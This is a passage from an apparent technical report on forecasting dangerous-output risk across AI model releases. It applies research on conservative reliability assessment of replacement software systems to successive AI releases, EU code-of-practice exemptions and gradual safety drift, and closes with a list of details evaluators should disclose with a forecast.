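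Rare, severe harms are the hardest to estimate. *Open Problems* notes that historical data on them are sparse or absent, so risk analysts may need expert judgement, and that researchers have barely studied the limits of such judgement for frontier AI. It also warns that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. For comparison, UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. An estimate of a one-in-10,000 risk based on data from twelve releases would depend almost entirely on the prior.

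The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to add a safety margin to their risk thresholds. According to *Open Problems*, this margin should allow for later gains in capability, tests that don't bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. A GEV forecast covers none of these, so the developer would have to add the code's margin to the forecast's own allowance for uncertainty about ξ.

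### What the previous release's record supports

A developer may argue that a new release is safe because the old one had a good record and the new one is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) study this argument in detail in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, considering cases such as a new emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor. They measure reliability by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when it has to act.

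Littlewood and colleagues assume that the old and new systems have the same requirements and operating environment. The assessor has confidence c that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's, and the new system then passes n representative, independent tests without a failure. Many priors fit the assessor's beliefs, so they find the one that gives the highest expected failure probability.

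In the table, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

| Tests passed by the new system | Worst case, c = 90% | Worst case, c = 99% | Worst case, c = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

Without tests, even 90% confidence that the new system is an improvement supports only a weak claim about its reliability, because there could be a 10% chance that it always fails. Ten successful tests nearly rule that out. But no number of tests brings the worst-case failure probability below 0.1%, since both systems might fail at a rate of exactly one in 1,000 demands. To claim a lower probability, the assessor needs evidence that the old system may have been much better than that.

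An assessor who knows the old system's whole distribution of possible failure probabilities might use it as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old one. In one of their examples, the old system has an expected failure probability of about 0.1%. After the new system passes 100,000 tests, the worst case is 0.0026%, while using the old distribution as the prior gives 0.0009%.

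A partial improvement can make a bad system harder to catch in testing. A system that fails once in 100 demands would almost certainly fail at least once in 100,000 tests. If the developer improves it to one failure in 30,000 demands, it has about a 4% chance of passing them all. In the worst case, every bad old system has a replacement like this, and every very good one has a replacement that is no better.

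The mathematics can apply to AI if a "demand" is one attempt from a fixed source of prompts and a "failure" is a response that scores above a dangerous level. Three of its assumptions are much harder to meet.

The environment changes, partly because attackers look for flaws in the new release. Even ordinary software can fail when its environment changes. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, and Littlewood and colleagues cite this as a case where the new environment was wrongly believed to be no more demanding than the old one. Zhao treats security against attackers as separate from reliability and says it needs its own analysis.

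Confidence in an improvement is also harder to justify. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, describe several kinds of evidence for it. One of the strongest is adding an independent safety monitor, because the old system should also have failed on any demand where the new one fails. Similar reasoning applies to adding a filter to an unchanged model, but not to retraining the model, because the new weights can fail on prompts that the old ones handled safely.

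The third difficulty is that the results hold only if testing finds no failures. Red-teamers often find at least one, as AISI did with every system it tested.

The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, since evidence about a slightly different system is less relevant but still has some value. That seems right for a small patch to an AI model, but much less so for a new base model.

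The warning about priors does apply here. If an evaluator uses the record of the first twelve releases as the prior for the thirteenth, then tests the thirteenth and finds no dangerous response, the evaluator could be too optimistic about its safety, even if the thirteenth is certainly no worse than the first twelve.

This matters for regulation because the EU code relaxes some requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer". Their developers need not publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that "similarly safe" models can be exempt from independent external evaluation, with similarity judged partly on benchmarks. In the table above, the first ten tests contribute more than the next 9,990, so similarity is a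 better reason to shorten the external evaluation than to skip it.

Comparing each release only with the last one can also hide a slow decline in safety, which *Open Problems* likens to boiling a frog. If σ = 0.5 and the location rises by 0.1 per release, no single step looks alarming, but after ten releases high scores are about 7.4 times as common.

### What to disclose with a forecast

Readers can't judge a forecast of this kind from its headline number. The evaluator should publish at least the following:

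- The harm score, including the judge's version, the transform, and whether people checked the highest-scoring responses.
- The number of attempts per release, where the prompts came from, how the search worked, and whether safeguards were on.
- Every release in the series and every one left out, with the reasons, and whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the scores.
- The prior on each parameter, roughly how many releases the prior on ξ is worth, and the forecast under other reasonable priors.
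- The checks for drift, how large a trend they could have missed, and the forecast if the trend continues, stops or reverses.
- Which releases share a developer, base model or known jailbreak, and how the forecast changes if their scores are correlated.
- Every past forecast next to the score that followed, including the misses, and the error rates from simulations with the same number of releases.
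- The changes that would make the forecast out of date, such as a new base model, a new filter or a different judge.
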